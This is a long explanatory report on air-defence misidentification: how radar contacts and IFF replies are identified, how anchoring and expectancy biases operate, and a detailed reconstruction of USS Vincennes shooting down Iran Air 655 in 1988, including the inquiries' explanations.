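# First identifications and expectation in air-defence misidentification: Iran Air 655, the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and later cases

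## How a radar contact is identified, and how a first label can mislead

Air-defence misidentification means mistaking an aircraft for something else and acting on the mistake, at worst by shooting down an airliner or a friendly aircraft. An attack on one's own or allied forces is called fratricide, or friendly fire. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air 655 in 1988, and American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003. Iranian air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 in 2020, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 in 2024. In each case a person or a computer had given the aircraft a wrong label early on. Inquiries and critics differ on how far that first label caused the shooting and how far equipment, training or orders did. Judging between them requires knowing how a crew identifies a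 radar contact.

Two American systems, Aegis and Patriot, recur in these cases. Aegis combines the radar, computers and missiles on the Navy's cruisers and destroyers. Its crew works in the combat information centre, the room where sensor data appear on screens and officers decide whether to fire. Patriot is the Army's mobile ground system. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, a typical battery has a radar, an engagement control station, several launchers and support vehicles.

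The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a US doctrine manual, defines identification as both the process of determining whether an unknown contact is friendly or hostile and the resulting classification. Positive identification relies on physical evidence such as a sighting, a coded radio reply or the place the aircraft took off from. In procedural identification, crews assume that an aircraft keeping to the prescribed route, height and time is friendly, and they may assume that one breaking the rules is hostile if nothing else identifies it.

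### Detection and the default designation

On an Aegis ship, the radar picks up an echo, and a computer opens a track, gives it a number and keeps its range, bearing, course, speed and height up to date. An operator who selects the track, or "hooks" it, can read these figures on a small screen at the console. The echo carries little information about what the aircraft is. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), radar operators on the Vincennes could not judge a contact's size from its echo. Aegis could not recognise the type of aircraft either. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that this remained a matter for human judgement.

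The first label is often a default designation, the identity that standing orders give to a track when nobody yet knows what it is. An operator gave Iran Air 655 the default designation "unknown, assumed enemy" as the aircraft crossed the coast.

A contact's location can also determine its default label. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (U.S. Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) describes missile engagement zones, strips of airspace from which commanders exclude all friendly aircraft so that missile crews can treat anything inside as hostile. Crews can also apply one aircraft's identity to others that seem to be flying with it, a practice the Joint Chiefs of Staff call formation assessment. Their manual describes this as "guilt by association" and warns that it raises the risk of firing on friends and of sparing enemies.

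### The IFF query

The next step is to query the aircraft by radio, using identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator pointed the same way as the radar sends a pair of pulses at 1.03 gigahertz, and a transponder aboard the aircraft answers at 1.09 gigahertz. The time between the two query pulses sets the mode.

| Mode | Gap between query pulses | Users | Content of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
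| I | 3 microseconds | military | code for the aircraft's function |
| II | 5 microseconds | military | code for the aircraft's function |
| III (civil name: A) | 8 microseconds | military and civil | code for the individual aircraft |
| C | 21 microseconds | military and civil | height, from the aircraft's altimeter |
| IV | separate encrypted format | military | proof that the transponder holds the current key |

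An ordinary reply has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse. That allows 2¹², or 4,096, codes, which operators write as four digits from 0 to 7, such as 7700 for an emergency. In Mode IV, the transponder replies only to queries with the right encryption, so a correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because IFF can only identify friends. The aircraft's set may have failed, or an enemy may be jamming it. In the Mark XII system then in use, crews loaded the encryption keys by hand from printed lists, which was cumbersome and left room for mistakes, and many allied aircraft had no Mark XII set. Pilots also switch their transponders off. Several told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done so on entering enemy airspace over Vietnam, because they feared a query would give away their position.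 The problem continued after that war. In November 2001 a Pentagon council ordered stronger Mode IV procedures, and the ALSA Center followed with a manual, *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002).

An aircraft that doesn't answer an identification query is more likely to be friendly when few enemies are flying. Suppose that 95 of 100 aircraft in an area are friendly, that one friend in twenty fails to answer, and that no enemy ever answers. About five friends and five enemies will then be silent, so a silent aircraft is about equally likely to be either. With 99 friends and one enemy, five out of every six silent aircraft are friendly. The Office of Technology Assessment made the same point about wars in which the United States dominates the air, where an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly.

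A transponder reply can also mislead. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, so a civil-looking code does not prove that an aircraft is an airliner, and Iranian military aircraft had used all three of the older modes over the Persian Gulf. The reply may also be matched to the wrong aircraft. A transponder broadcasts its reply in every direction, and the equipment has to match it to a target by the direction of the beam and the distance. Some of the interrogator's energy leaks out sideways and can trigger transponders that the operator did not mean to query, so some interrogators send an extra pulse to stop those transponders from replying.

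On Aegis ships in 1988, the main computer always tied IFF data to a numbered track, but an operator could also query aircraft from a separate panel. This panel displayed replies only from a chosen band of distance, the range gate, which did not follow the track. If the operator selected an aircraft above an airfield and did not move the gate, the aircraft flew out of it, and a reply from a military plane parked on the ground could then appear to come from the aircraft in flight. Over a warm sea, a layer of air can act as a duct and carry such a signal well beyond its normal range. U.S. Department of Defense investigators offered this as the explanation for a military code that the Vincennes crew attributed to Iran Air 655.

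### Timetables, flight path, emissions and warnings

People did most of the remaining checks on an Aegis ship. An identification supervisor could compare the track with airline timetables and with the air corridors drawn on the large displays. In the Gulf in 1988 these comparisons were of little help. Eighteen commercial routes covered at least half the navigable water, and a warplane could fly along them too. At least 1,775 airline flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week of July, but ships had only a printed schedule and no current information on delays.

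The computer measures a contact's speed and height, and a person has to decide what they mean. Iranian F-14 fighters flew at 350 to 400 knots on patrol, and an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370, so a contact at 360 knots could be either. Height distinguishes them better. The investigators rated it among the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile, because a crew would be unlikely to consider an aircraft above 25,000 feet a threat. But the captain's large displays could not show current height, so he had to read it from the small screen at his console or hear it from someone else.

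Every radar has its own frequencies, pulse shapes and repetition rate, so a ship that picks up an aircraft's radar transmissions can often tell what kind of radar it carries. An airliner's weather radar would be evidence that the aircraft is civilian. Detecting no radar is inconclusive, because a fighter can fly with its radar off. Some radars can also help identify an aircraft's engines, because spinning fan blades slightly shift the frequency of the echo, and the large, slow fans of a transport produce a different pattern from the small, fast fans of a fighter. This method depends on the viewing angle, and it identifies the engine rather than the aircraft. Some Boeing 757 airliners have the same type of engine as the military C-17.

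Finally, the crew calls the aircraft by radio, on 243.0 megahertz for military pilots and 121.5 for everyone. The warnings used in 1988 gave a course, a speed and sometimes a position, but they did not make clear to pilots which aircraft the crew was calling. The crew cannot know whether the pilot heard unless he answers or turns away.

### Who decides, and how much the computer does

US doctrine distinguishes the authority to assign an identity to a contact, the authority to commit a weapon to a target, and the authority to engage it. One commander may hold all three, but each requires a separate decision. On an Aegis ship in 1988, the captain made the decision to engage by turning a firing key, and a missile supervisor pressed a button to authorise the launch.

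In a Patriot battery the computer also sorts tracks by identity, ranks them by urgency and classifies some as missiles from the way they fly. This missile classification mattered greatly in 2003. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for an MIT course, describes the two people who work with the computer: a tactical control officer, who identifies targets and decides on engagement, and a tactical control assistant, who helps with the tracks and fires. Coloured lights mark friends green, unknowns amber and hostiles red. The crew can send an IFF query, call up a track's flight history or ask other units, such as radar aircraft. Bertuccelli allowed 10 to 60 seconds for these checks. In semi-automatic mode the system does nothing until the crew responds, whereas in automatic mode it engages unless somebody overrides it.

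Patriot batteries of the early 1990s could not positively identify enemy aircraft on their own. They depended on higher headquarters, and in a large battle overloaded data links could delay the answer. Both Patriot and Aegis can assign identities automatically. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, this can reduce the crew's workload and speed up identification in a crowded sky, but it can also cause misidentifications that lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or unintended protection for an enemy.

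### Anchoring and three related terms

In their 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman gave the name anchoring to people's tendency to start a numerical estimate from an initial value and adjust it too little. In one experiment, subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel showed 10, and 45 in the group whose wheel showed 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In another experiment, high-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw the numbers in descending order and 512 among those who saw them in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. These students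 were closer to a radar operator's position than the wheel subjects were, because they made their own anchor from the first few steps of a calculation, under time pressure.

But "hostile" is not a number, so to say that a crew anchored on it, we have to assume an underlying quantity, such as the crew's estimate of the chance of attack, which starts high and comes down too slowly. Experiments on air-defence officers have tested this idea by changing the order in which evidence arrives. More importantly for the incidents, a label on a track usually rests on some evidence, whereas a wheel of fortune provides no information about the United Nations.

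Expectancy is a belief about what is likely to appear, held before there is any contact. It can come from an intelligence warning or from habit. Of 150 radio challenges that American ships issued in the Gulf between 2 June and 2 July 1988, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. A crew that based its expectations on those challenges would think airliners were rare, although more than a thousand crossed the Gulf every week.

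Confirmation bias affects how people handle evidence once they hold a belief, wherever the belief came from. An operator who thinks a track is a fighter might keep querying it for a military code and never check the airline timetable. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output without checking it when other evidence calls for a check. It depends on who or what supplied the identification, and a computer's latest message can produce it as easily as its first.

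Asking what would have prevented the error helps distinguish anchoring, expectancy, confirmation bias and automation bias. The error points to anchoring if a different first label on the same data would have prevented it, and to expectancy if a different briefing that morning would have. It points to confirmation bias if a second officer who had not heard the label would have chosen better checks, and to automation bias if the crew would have questioned the same wrong identity from a colleague. All four can affect one crew at the same time.

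### From label to shooting

A wrong first label can lead to a shooting by triggering a rule, by replacing a check, or by changing what people perceive or remember.

A wrong label can lead to a shootdown through the firing rules alone, without biasing the crew's judgement. Air-defence units work under a weapons control status. Under "free" they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, under "tight" only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "hold" only in self-defence or on a formal order. Once a track is labelled "hostile", a crew under "tight" may fire at it, whatever its members privately think. To test this explanation, an investigator needs the orders in force that day and must establish whether they would have let the crew fire on the same data under another label. In the Gulf War of 1991, Patriot batteries were under permanent "hold" against aircraft.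 The Office of Technology Assessment credited that order for the absence of any ground-to-air fratricide, despite numerous violations of the Army's air-defence areas. The order also meant that Patriot played almost no part in defence against aircraft.

To judge whether a label replaced checking, investigators look at what operators did and didn't do. Aegis tapes record button presses at many consoles, so they show who selected a track and when. But the 1988 investigation could not recover the console actions of the captain, his tactical action officer or his air-warfare adviser, whose checks mattered most. A missing check also proves little by itself, because the crew may have had no time for it. It is good evidence only if the check was available, could have been done in the seconds they had, and would have given a different answer. Repetition can hide the lack of checking. Tversky and Kahneman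 noted that inputs which duplicate each other make people more confident but less accurate. When three operators repeat a label from the same voice circuit, their captain still has only one observation.

Altered perception or memory is the hardest to establish. It requires comparing a timed record of the sensor data with what operators said at that moment. Testimony from the following week is not enough, because a witness who gives the wrong speed may have misread it or may be misremembering it. The direction of the errors helps, because misreadings produced by a label should tend to fit that label, while chance misreadings should show no such pattern. But one incident yields only a few errors, so this test is weak. Experimenters can test the effect better by showing many crews the same data under different labels.

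A first label can be a sensible starting belief, so even clear proof that it swayed a crew would not prove bias. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by how much more likely that evidence is if the aircraft is hostile than if it is not. Suppose the odds that a track is hostile are 4 to 1, based on good intelligence, and then a sign appears that is twice as common among airliners as among attackers. The odds fall to 2 to 1, so a crew that keeps its label has reasoned correctly, even if the aircraft turns out to be an airliner. If the sign were twenty times as common among airliners, the odds would fall to 1 to 5, and keeping the label would need some other explanation. Crews and investigators rarely have such figures.

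People can also drop a sound starting belief too easily. Tversky and Kahneman told some subjects that a group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. They then described a man called Dick in a way that fitted either profession. Subjects in both conditions put the chance that he was an engineer at one half, apparently disregarding the proportions once they had a description, even an uninformative one.

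A default label such as "unknown, assumed enemy" can also mislead. Crews assign it by rule when they don't know what a contact is, so a crew that later treats it as evidence of hostility counts the same suspicion twice. The decision to fire also doesn't show how firmly anyone believed the label. A captain who put the chance of attack at one in five might still fire if he thought he could lose the ship by waiting.

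## Iran Air 655: what the crew of USS Vincennes saw and reported

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an Airbus A300 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing everyone aboard. Iran put the number at 290 passengers and crew in its case at the International Court of Justice. The ship's radar had picked up the aircraft about seven minutes before the missiles hit, and the ship's crew had called it an F-14 fighter for more than half of that time.

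Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation. His team began interviewing the crew three days after the shooting, and technicians recovered radar data from the ship's magnetic tapes, which give the aircraft's position, height and speed second by second. Testimony is the main source for what people saw, heard and said, and the investigators often had to estimate when events happened. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing* (1988) is the less censored of two public texts of the findings. Its times are in Greenwich time, three and a half hours behind Bandar Abbas, the Iranian airfield the airliner left, and its distances are in nautical miles.

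### What the crew expected

A little over a year earlier, the crew of another American ship had made the opposite mistake. On the evening of 17 May 1987, a radar aircraft warned the frigate USS Stark of an approaching Iraqi Mirage fighter, according to the US Naval Institute. Iraq was at war with Iran but not with the United States. The warning caused no alarm because Iraqi aircraft flew down the Gulf on most nights to hunt tankers carrying Iranian oil, according to MiGFlug's *Nobody Agrees What Attacked the Stark*, an article on a commercial aviation site. The Stark's crew did not treat this aircraft as a threat, and it hit the ship with two missiles. Crane's *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (2019) reports 37 sailors dead and 21 wounded.

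The Iraqi pilot seems to have misjudged his target too. He was sure it was inside a zone Iran had closed to foreign ships, where Iraq treated every ship as hostile. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that American tracking data put the Stark 10 to 15 miles outside the zone, though Iraq disputed this.

Admiral Crowe signed his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Attack on the USS Stark* (1987) on 3 September 1987. Five days later the Joint Chiefs issued a new notice telling pilots over the Gulf to listen on the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves, and warning that silence could expose them to American defensive measures. Under revised rules of engagement, captains did not have to wait until they were shot at. One standing order for the region read, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

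The same orders included a passage from September 1986 that named suicide attack as the most serious threat. Such an attack would most likely come from a craft that seemed to be operating normally until the last moment. A crew that took this seriously would have had little reason to be reassured by an aircraft that flew like an airliner. However, the rules required a captain to identify an aircraft positively before he declared it hostile and fired, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent.

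Crews had also learned from recent events to watch Bandar Abbas, which fighters and airliners shared. On 18 April 1988 the US Navy fought Iranian forces in the waters where the Vincennes would later fire. Eleven Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas that day, and those that threatened American ships did not answer IFF queries in any mode. One F-4 ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching, and USS Wainwright damaged it with missiles.

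On 25 June Iran moved at least one F-14, and possibly three, to the same airfield. F-14s then flew daily patrols through 2 July. The patrols on 1 and 2 July began at 07:00. Iran Air 655 took off at 06:47 on 3 July, and a fighter leaving at about that time would have fitted the week's pattern. American ships had challenged no Iranian F-14s in the first half of June, but by 2 July they had challenged seven.

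The evidence that an F-14 would attack a ship was weaker. When the regional command told the Vincennes about the F-14s on 26 June, it described them as a greater threat to allied aircraft. The investigators found no record of F-14s dropping bombs. Iran could have adapted an F-14 to do so, but the aircraft would have had to come within two miles of its target. Iranian fighters of any type had rarely attacked shipping since August 1986, and the latest confirmed case was in February 1988.

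The warnings for the Fourth of July weekend were also general. Crowe wrote that American forces had been warned that "some type of unusual assault" was possible. A message sent to the Vincennes shortly before the weekend predicted that Iran would retaliate for Iraqi air raids with the Revolutionary Guard's small boats. On the morning of the shootdown, neither the ship's sensors nor outside sources indicated that Iranian aircraft were about to act.

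### The gun battle and the people in the room

At 06:15 one of the small boats fired at the Vincennes's helicopter, and the cruiser and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery closed in at high speed. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history command, describes the fire as ten machine-gun rounds ahead of the helicopter. The cruiser entered Iranian territorial waters while pursuing the boats and opened fire on them at 06:43, four minutes before the airliner took off.

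The captain, William Rogers, directed the fight from the combat information centre. He considered the boats the most immediate danger and kept his own display on them. His tactical action officer ran the surface battle. His air-warfare adviser, who sat to his left, was responsible for summing up the air picture for him and also handled the radio link to headquarters. An anti-air coordinator supervised the consoles that followed aircraft. The most important console operators for this account were the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator, who reported tracks to other ships. They all talked over shared voice circuits, which were so busy that the crew had to switch between two of them during the action.

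An Iranian P-3 patrol plane flying about 62 miles to the west added to the suspicion, because the Americans thought it could be gathering targeting information for an attacker. When the crew challenged it at 06:48, its pilot answered that he was on a search mission and would stay clear.

### From "unknown, assumed enemy" to "F-14"

Iran Air 655 flew from Bandar Abbas to Dubai every Sunday and Tuesday, a trip of about half an hour. That Sunday it left 27 minutes late. The control tower had assigned it the Mode III code 6760, and the pilot had switched on the transponder before take-off. He was cleared to climb to 14,000 feet along Amber 59, an air corridor 20 miles wide over this stretch.

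The Vincennes's radar picked up the aircraft at 06:47, when it was over the runway, 47 miles away and at 900 feet. As the aircraft crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", the default that local orders required for every track that began in Iran. The ship first gave the track the number 4474. A minute later the computer replaced this with 4131, the number that the frigate USS Sides had given the same aircraft. Later explanations of the error included this change.

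The origin of the label "F-14" is uncertain. The air-warfare adviser and the operator on the civil distress frequency both believed that the ship's signals-intelligence room had reported an F-14 soon after take-off. The man on duty in that room denied reporting one. The tactical information coordinator remembered hearing "possible F-4". Fogarty thought that the room had probably given the first alert, and that the crew believed it had in any case. If he was right, some of the crew had the label in mind before anyone saw a military code.

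When the track appeared, the identification supervisor checked the airline timetable at his console but found no match. In Cox's account, the anti-air coordinator asked a sailor to check and was told there was no such flight. Cox blames the mistake on the dark room, the time zone difference and the flight's late departure.

The time zones could easily have confused someone. The timetable listed the flight for 09:50 Iranian time. It took off at 10:17 Iranian time, which was 09:47 on the clock that Cox uses for the battle. Someone who compared the timetable with that clock without converting would have thought the flight was due in three minutes, when it was 27 minutes late. The investigators' list for that day has no other civil departure from Bandar Abbas until 12:40. Headquarters had first sent ships a timetable listing this flight only five days earlier.

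At 06:49 the anti-air coordinator ordered radio warnings, and the first went out on the military distress frequency. The aircraft was then about 40 miles away at about 4,000 feet.

At about 06:50, a shell jammed in the forward gun, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the rear gun to bear, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks. At about the same time, the aircraft came within 34 miles, and the identification supervisor reported a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. According to the investigators' time line, he announced a "possible F-14" to all stations. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, quoted the announcement in his endorsement as "Mode II-1100, breaks as F-14", without the word "possible".

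The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III, so the reply did not rule out an F-14, but it did not confirm the one reading on which the F-14 label was now based. He still reported the track to other ships as an F-14. In the same minute, another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large display, and the adviser told headquarters that an inbound Iranian F-14 had ignored a warning.

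### Held fire at 20 miles

At 06:51, with the aircraft 28 miles away, the adviser told headquarters that the Vincennes intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force, agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no live radar picture of his own and no time to check the ship's report. He agreed partly because the Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14.

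The F-14 label spread unevenly through the ship's radio warnings. On the military frequency, the operator called an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" at 06:49, an "Iranian fighter" at 06:51 and an "Iranian F-14" at 06:52. On the civil distress frequency, another operator still addressed an "unknown aircraft" at 06:52, having told the pilot a minute earlier that his identity was not known. He may simply have been following the standard wording. An F-14 pilot could have heard the military warnings, but the airliner could receive only the civil frequency, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988*.

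Also at 06:51, by the investigators' estimate, one officer watched the aircraft's height rise slowly through 8,000 to 9,000 feet. He jumped up and called out to the captain and the adviser, "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. The time line records no further discussion of the idea, and nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 identification. The ship's data link gave the height as 8,500 feet in that minute, so the officer had read it correctly.

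The aircraft reached 20 miles at 06:52. The adviser asked to fire, but Rogers held off because the ship's receivers had detected no radar signals that would confirm the aircraft was a fighter. He ordered the crew to point a fire-control radar at the aircraft. Fighters usually carry equipment that alerts the pilot to such a beam, but airliners normally do not.

The adviser later recalled that the aircraft seemed to veer towards the Montgomery after this order, but the tapes show that its course stayed within about two degrees of 210 from then until impact. They also suggest that the Vincennes had not yet switched on the beam. The missile supervisor pressed the request button more than twenty times, but the requests failed because the anti-air coordinator had not completed the authorisation. The system assigned a radar to the track only after the captain had turned the firing key. USS Sides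 had locked its own missile radar on the aircraft at about 06:48, without any visible effect.

### Reports of descent, and the launch

Until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at roughly 06:53:45, the heights and distances that Rogers heard on his voice circuit were correct. The tactical information coordinator remembered a height of 11,000 feet at 15 miles, which matches the tapes. He then began to call out reports whenever there was a gap in the talk, because he feared that the captain's group was forgetting the aircraft during the battle with the boats. By the end he was shouting. He now reported that the aircraft was descending, while the tapes show it climbing through 12,000 feet.

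The adviser accepted these reports and told Rogers, as fact, that the aircraft had left its flight path and was diving towards the ship at increasing speed. Its speed had indeed increased, from 232 knots at 06:48 to 382 knots at 14 miles, as a climbing airliner's does.

The timing of the first report of descent is uncertain. The coordinator testified that he reported falling altitude when the aircraft was 11 miles away, possibly at 10 miles, and at 9. The tapes show the aircraft at 12 miles at the start of 06:54 and at 10 miles at 06:54:22, so it passed 11 miles a few seconds after Rogers turned the firing key. If the coordinator remembered the distances correctly, his reports came too late to affect the decision to fire. Crowe's endorsement places the first report earlier, when the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, about 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. Others also remembered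 hearing of a descent before the launch, and one operator said he had announced it when the aircraft was between 25 and 20 miles away.

USS Sides gave the last warning on the civil frequency, at about 15.5 miles, and unlike the Vincennes it named the aircraft's Mode III code. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*, the International Civil Aviation Organization found that only one request for identification was specifically coded for the airliner. That request was probably the warning from Sides.

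Rogers turned the key at 06:54:05. The first missile left the launcher at 06:54:22 and the other at 06:54:23. At about this time the pilot made a routine report to Bandar Abbas that he was passing 12,000 feet. The first missile hit at 06:54:43. The aircraft was eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet and 383 knots, still climbing and still inside its corridor.

Fogarty listed sixteen grounds for the captain's decision. The tapes wholly or partly contradict four of them: the military code, the descent, the veer towards the Montgomery and the manoeuvre into an attack position. Most of the others were true of Iran Air 655 but would also have been true of a fighter. The airliner came from an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft, headed for the ship, did not answer and emitted no radar signal that the ship could detect.

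### Recorded and reported values

At 07:19 the Vincennes reported shooting down an F-14. By 14:45 headquarters had noted that Iran Air 655 was overdue in Dubai. The ship's written report, sent at 16:30, still described an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. The table compares what the ship's system recorded with what people reported at the time or remembered afterwards.

| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported or recalled |
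|---|---|---|
| Mode II code | none | 1100 (identification supervisor, anti-air coordinator, an air controller) |
| Mode III code | 6760 throughout | 6675 (identification supervisor, an air controller, written report) |
| Height at about 40 miles | about 4,000 feet | 9,800 feet (air-warfare adviser) |
| Height at 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet (a tracking operator) |
| Height at 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet (a console operator) |
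| Height at 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (tactical information coordinator); 7,700 feet (an air controller) |
| Height at launch, 10 miles | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet (tactical information coordinator); 7,800 feet (a tracking operator); 6,000 to 7,000 feet (anti-air coordinator) |
| Speed in the last minute | 380 to 385 knots | 445 knots (identification supervisor, written report) |
| Course near the end | about 210 degrees | 185 degrees (written report) |
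| Climb or descent | climb throughout, to 13,500 feet at impact | descent |

Crew members remembered the aircraft as higher than it was at long range and lower than it was at short range. The tracking operator recalled it at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away and 7,800 feet at 10 miles, which would be a steep descent, but it climbed about 4,500 feet over that distance. These errors are consistent with a belief that the aircraft was an attacking fighter.

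Expectation doesn't explain the wrong Mode III code, because 6675 looks no more military than the correct code, 6760. The investigators attributed the error to poor memory. Several people gave the same wrong code, which suggests that they got it from one another, over the voice circuit or in conversation afterwards.

Some of the low heights may be real readings that people later placed at the wrong time. After the missiles hit, the aircraft fell through 10,500 feet at 06:55:04, 8,300 at 06:55:14 and 6,500 at 06:55:24. One air controller recalled 7,800 feet at a distance of six miles, and the US Department of Defense investigators matched this to the falling wreckage 33 seconds after impact. Such a memory error can explain what crew members wrote or recalled afterwards, but not the reports of descent that others heard before the launch. The investigators proposed "scenario fulfilment", an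 unconscious distortion of data to fit an expected story, to explain those reports.

### How an airliner seemed to send a military code

Airbus had never delivered an A300 with Mode II equipment. The ship's main computer queried tracks in all the older modes once a minute, and in seven minutes it recorded no Mode II reply from Flight 655. The Mode II reading of 1100 came from the identification supervisor's separate IFF panel, whose replies the computer did not always link to a track.

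The false reading probably arose because the panel's range gate did not follow the aircraft. The supervisor hooked the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds, but the gate stayed on the airfield. The panel was therefore still picking up replies from the airfield when the airliner was several miles closer to the ship.

The ship was more than 40 miles from the airfield, and at that distance the curve of the earth would normally block a signal from a parked aircraft. That morning the air temperature was 28.3 degrees Celsius, the sea temperature was 30 degrees and the humidity was 62 per cent. Specialists calculated from the ship's weather data that a layer of air up to about 485 feet was acting as a duct, bending radio waves to follow the surface. Evaporation had formed a second duct in the lowest 78 feet. The specialists found that IFF signals would travel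 well in both. The radar tapes support this finding, as they show the ship's main radar detecting objects far beyond its usual range.

Nobody established which aircraft sent the reply. The investigators said that an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport could have sent it from the ground. In his endorsement, Crist called the explanation plausible but treated the source as unverified. The explanation fits badly with the testimony of a tracking operator, who remembered seeing Mode II on his own panel just once, when the aircraft was 20 miles away. The supervisor's range gate has no bearing on what the operator saw on his own panel.

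The investigators also considered two smaller sources of confusion. A maintenance check completed after the shooting found no output from one of the sixteen phase shifters that steer the IFF antenna's beam. This could have let in occasional replies from outside the beam, but the investigators did not consider the fault significant. The second source was an Iranian C-130 that took off just as the missiles left the ship. It was sending code 11 in Mode I, which is easy to confuse with code 1100 in Mode II. Because it took off about four minutes after the supervisor's announcement, it can explain only later sightings and memories, unless its transponder was already on while it was on the ground.

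### What the large displays left out

Rogers and his senior officers followed the battle on four flat screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed a track's position, course, speed and identity, but not its height in real time. An operator could add a tag of up to 24 characters. From 06:50, anyone who looked at the track on the large display could see "F-14" but not that the aircraft was climbing.

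The small readout at each console gave an aircraft's height, but the investigators' list of its contents includes no rate of climb, so an operator had to compare readings over time to tell whether an aircraft was rising. Rogers did not usually work from his own readout because he thought his operators were better trained to read it, and during the battle he had it set to show the boats. The adviser had a readout directly in front of him but did not check it before he passed on the reports of descent. He testified that he "had no reason to doubt them."

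The display also drew the air corridor, Amber 59, as a single line slightly west of its true centre rather than as a band 20 miles wide. It therefore did not show that the airliner was well within the corridor, about three and a half miles west of the centreline when the missiles hit. Rogers had seen airliners keep exactly to the middle and counted the difference as a reason for suspicion.

### What USS Sides saw

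The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and had the same aircraft on its radar. The investigators had no data tapes from the Sides and relied on its crew's testimony, which agreed with the Vincennes's tapes on the main points. The crew remembered the aircraft climbing steadily through 5,000 feet, then 9,000 or 10,000, to about 11,000. They read Mode III codes in the 6700s and reported no military code.

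Two men on the Sides judged that the aircraft was a "Haj flight", the American crews' name for the regular Iran Air service across the Gulf. They said they had told their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. An observer described growing excitement and shouting in the room about a commercial aircraft.

The captain of the Sides, Commander David Carlson, had heard the Vincennes call the aircraft an F-14. He decided it was no threat and turned his attention to the P-3. According to the investigation, his reasons were the distance at which the aircraft would pass his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar signals, and precedent. That judgement was easier for him because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not fighting small boats.

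According to Cox, Carlson concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, but did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave it a better picture than his own. Carlson could have given investigators the reasons he did without having reached that conclusion. One of them, an F-14's weakness against ships, matters only if the aircraft might be an F-14, so he may have doubted that the aircraft was a threat more than he doubted that it was an F-14.

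## Iran Air 655: how inquiries and critics explained the error

Rear Admiral Fogarty signed his findings on 28 July 1988. General Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, commented on them on 5 August, and Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did so on 18 August. Their comments and Fogarty's findings appear together in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the result on 19 August. He and Crowe then gave reporters a 53-page public version, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

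All three officers defended Captain Rogers's decision to fire. They disagreed about how much the false reports had mattered and whether the Navy should reprimand anyone for them.

### Fogarty: sound equipment and a crew under stress

Fogarty found that Aegis had performed excellently and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent, and he recommended no punishment. By his count, Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he gave most of his attention to the gunboats. Fogarty also held Iran partly responsible because it had let an airliner fly low over a battle.

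These findings did not explain the false reports. The tapes and the witnesses disagreed, so Fogarty asked the Navy's Medical Corps for help, and it sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They reached Bahrain after the hearing had closed. Drawing on their advice, Fogarty wrote that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". (Task fixation means concentrating so hard on one job that other information gets little attention.)

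On this account, the military code convinced both the identification supervisor, who announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and the tactical information coordinator, who reported tracks to other ships. The coordinator then unconsciously altered what he passed on until it fitted an attack, which Fogarty called "scenario fulfilment".

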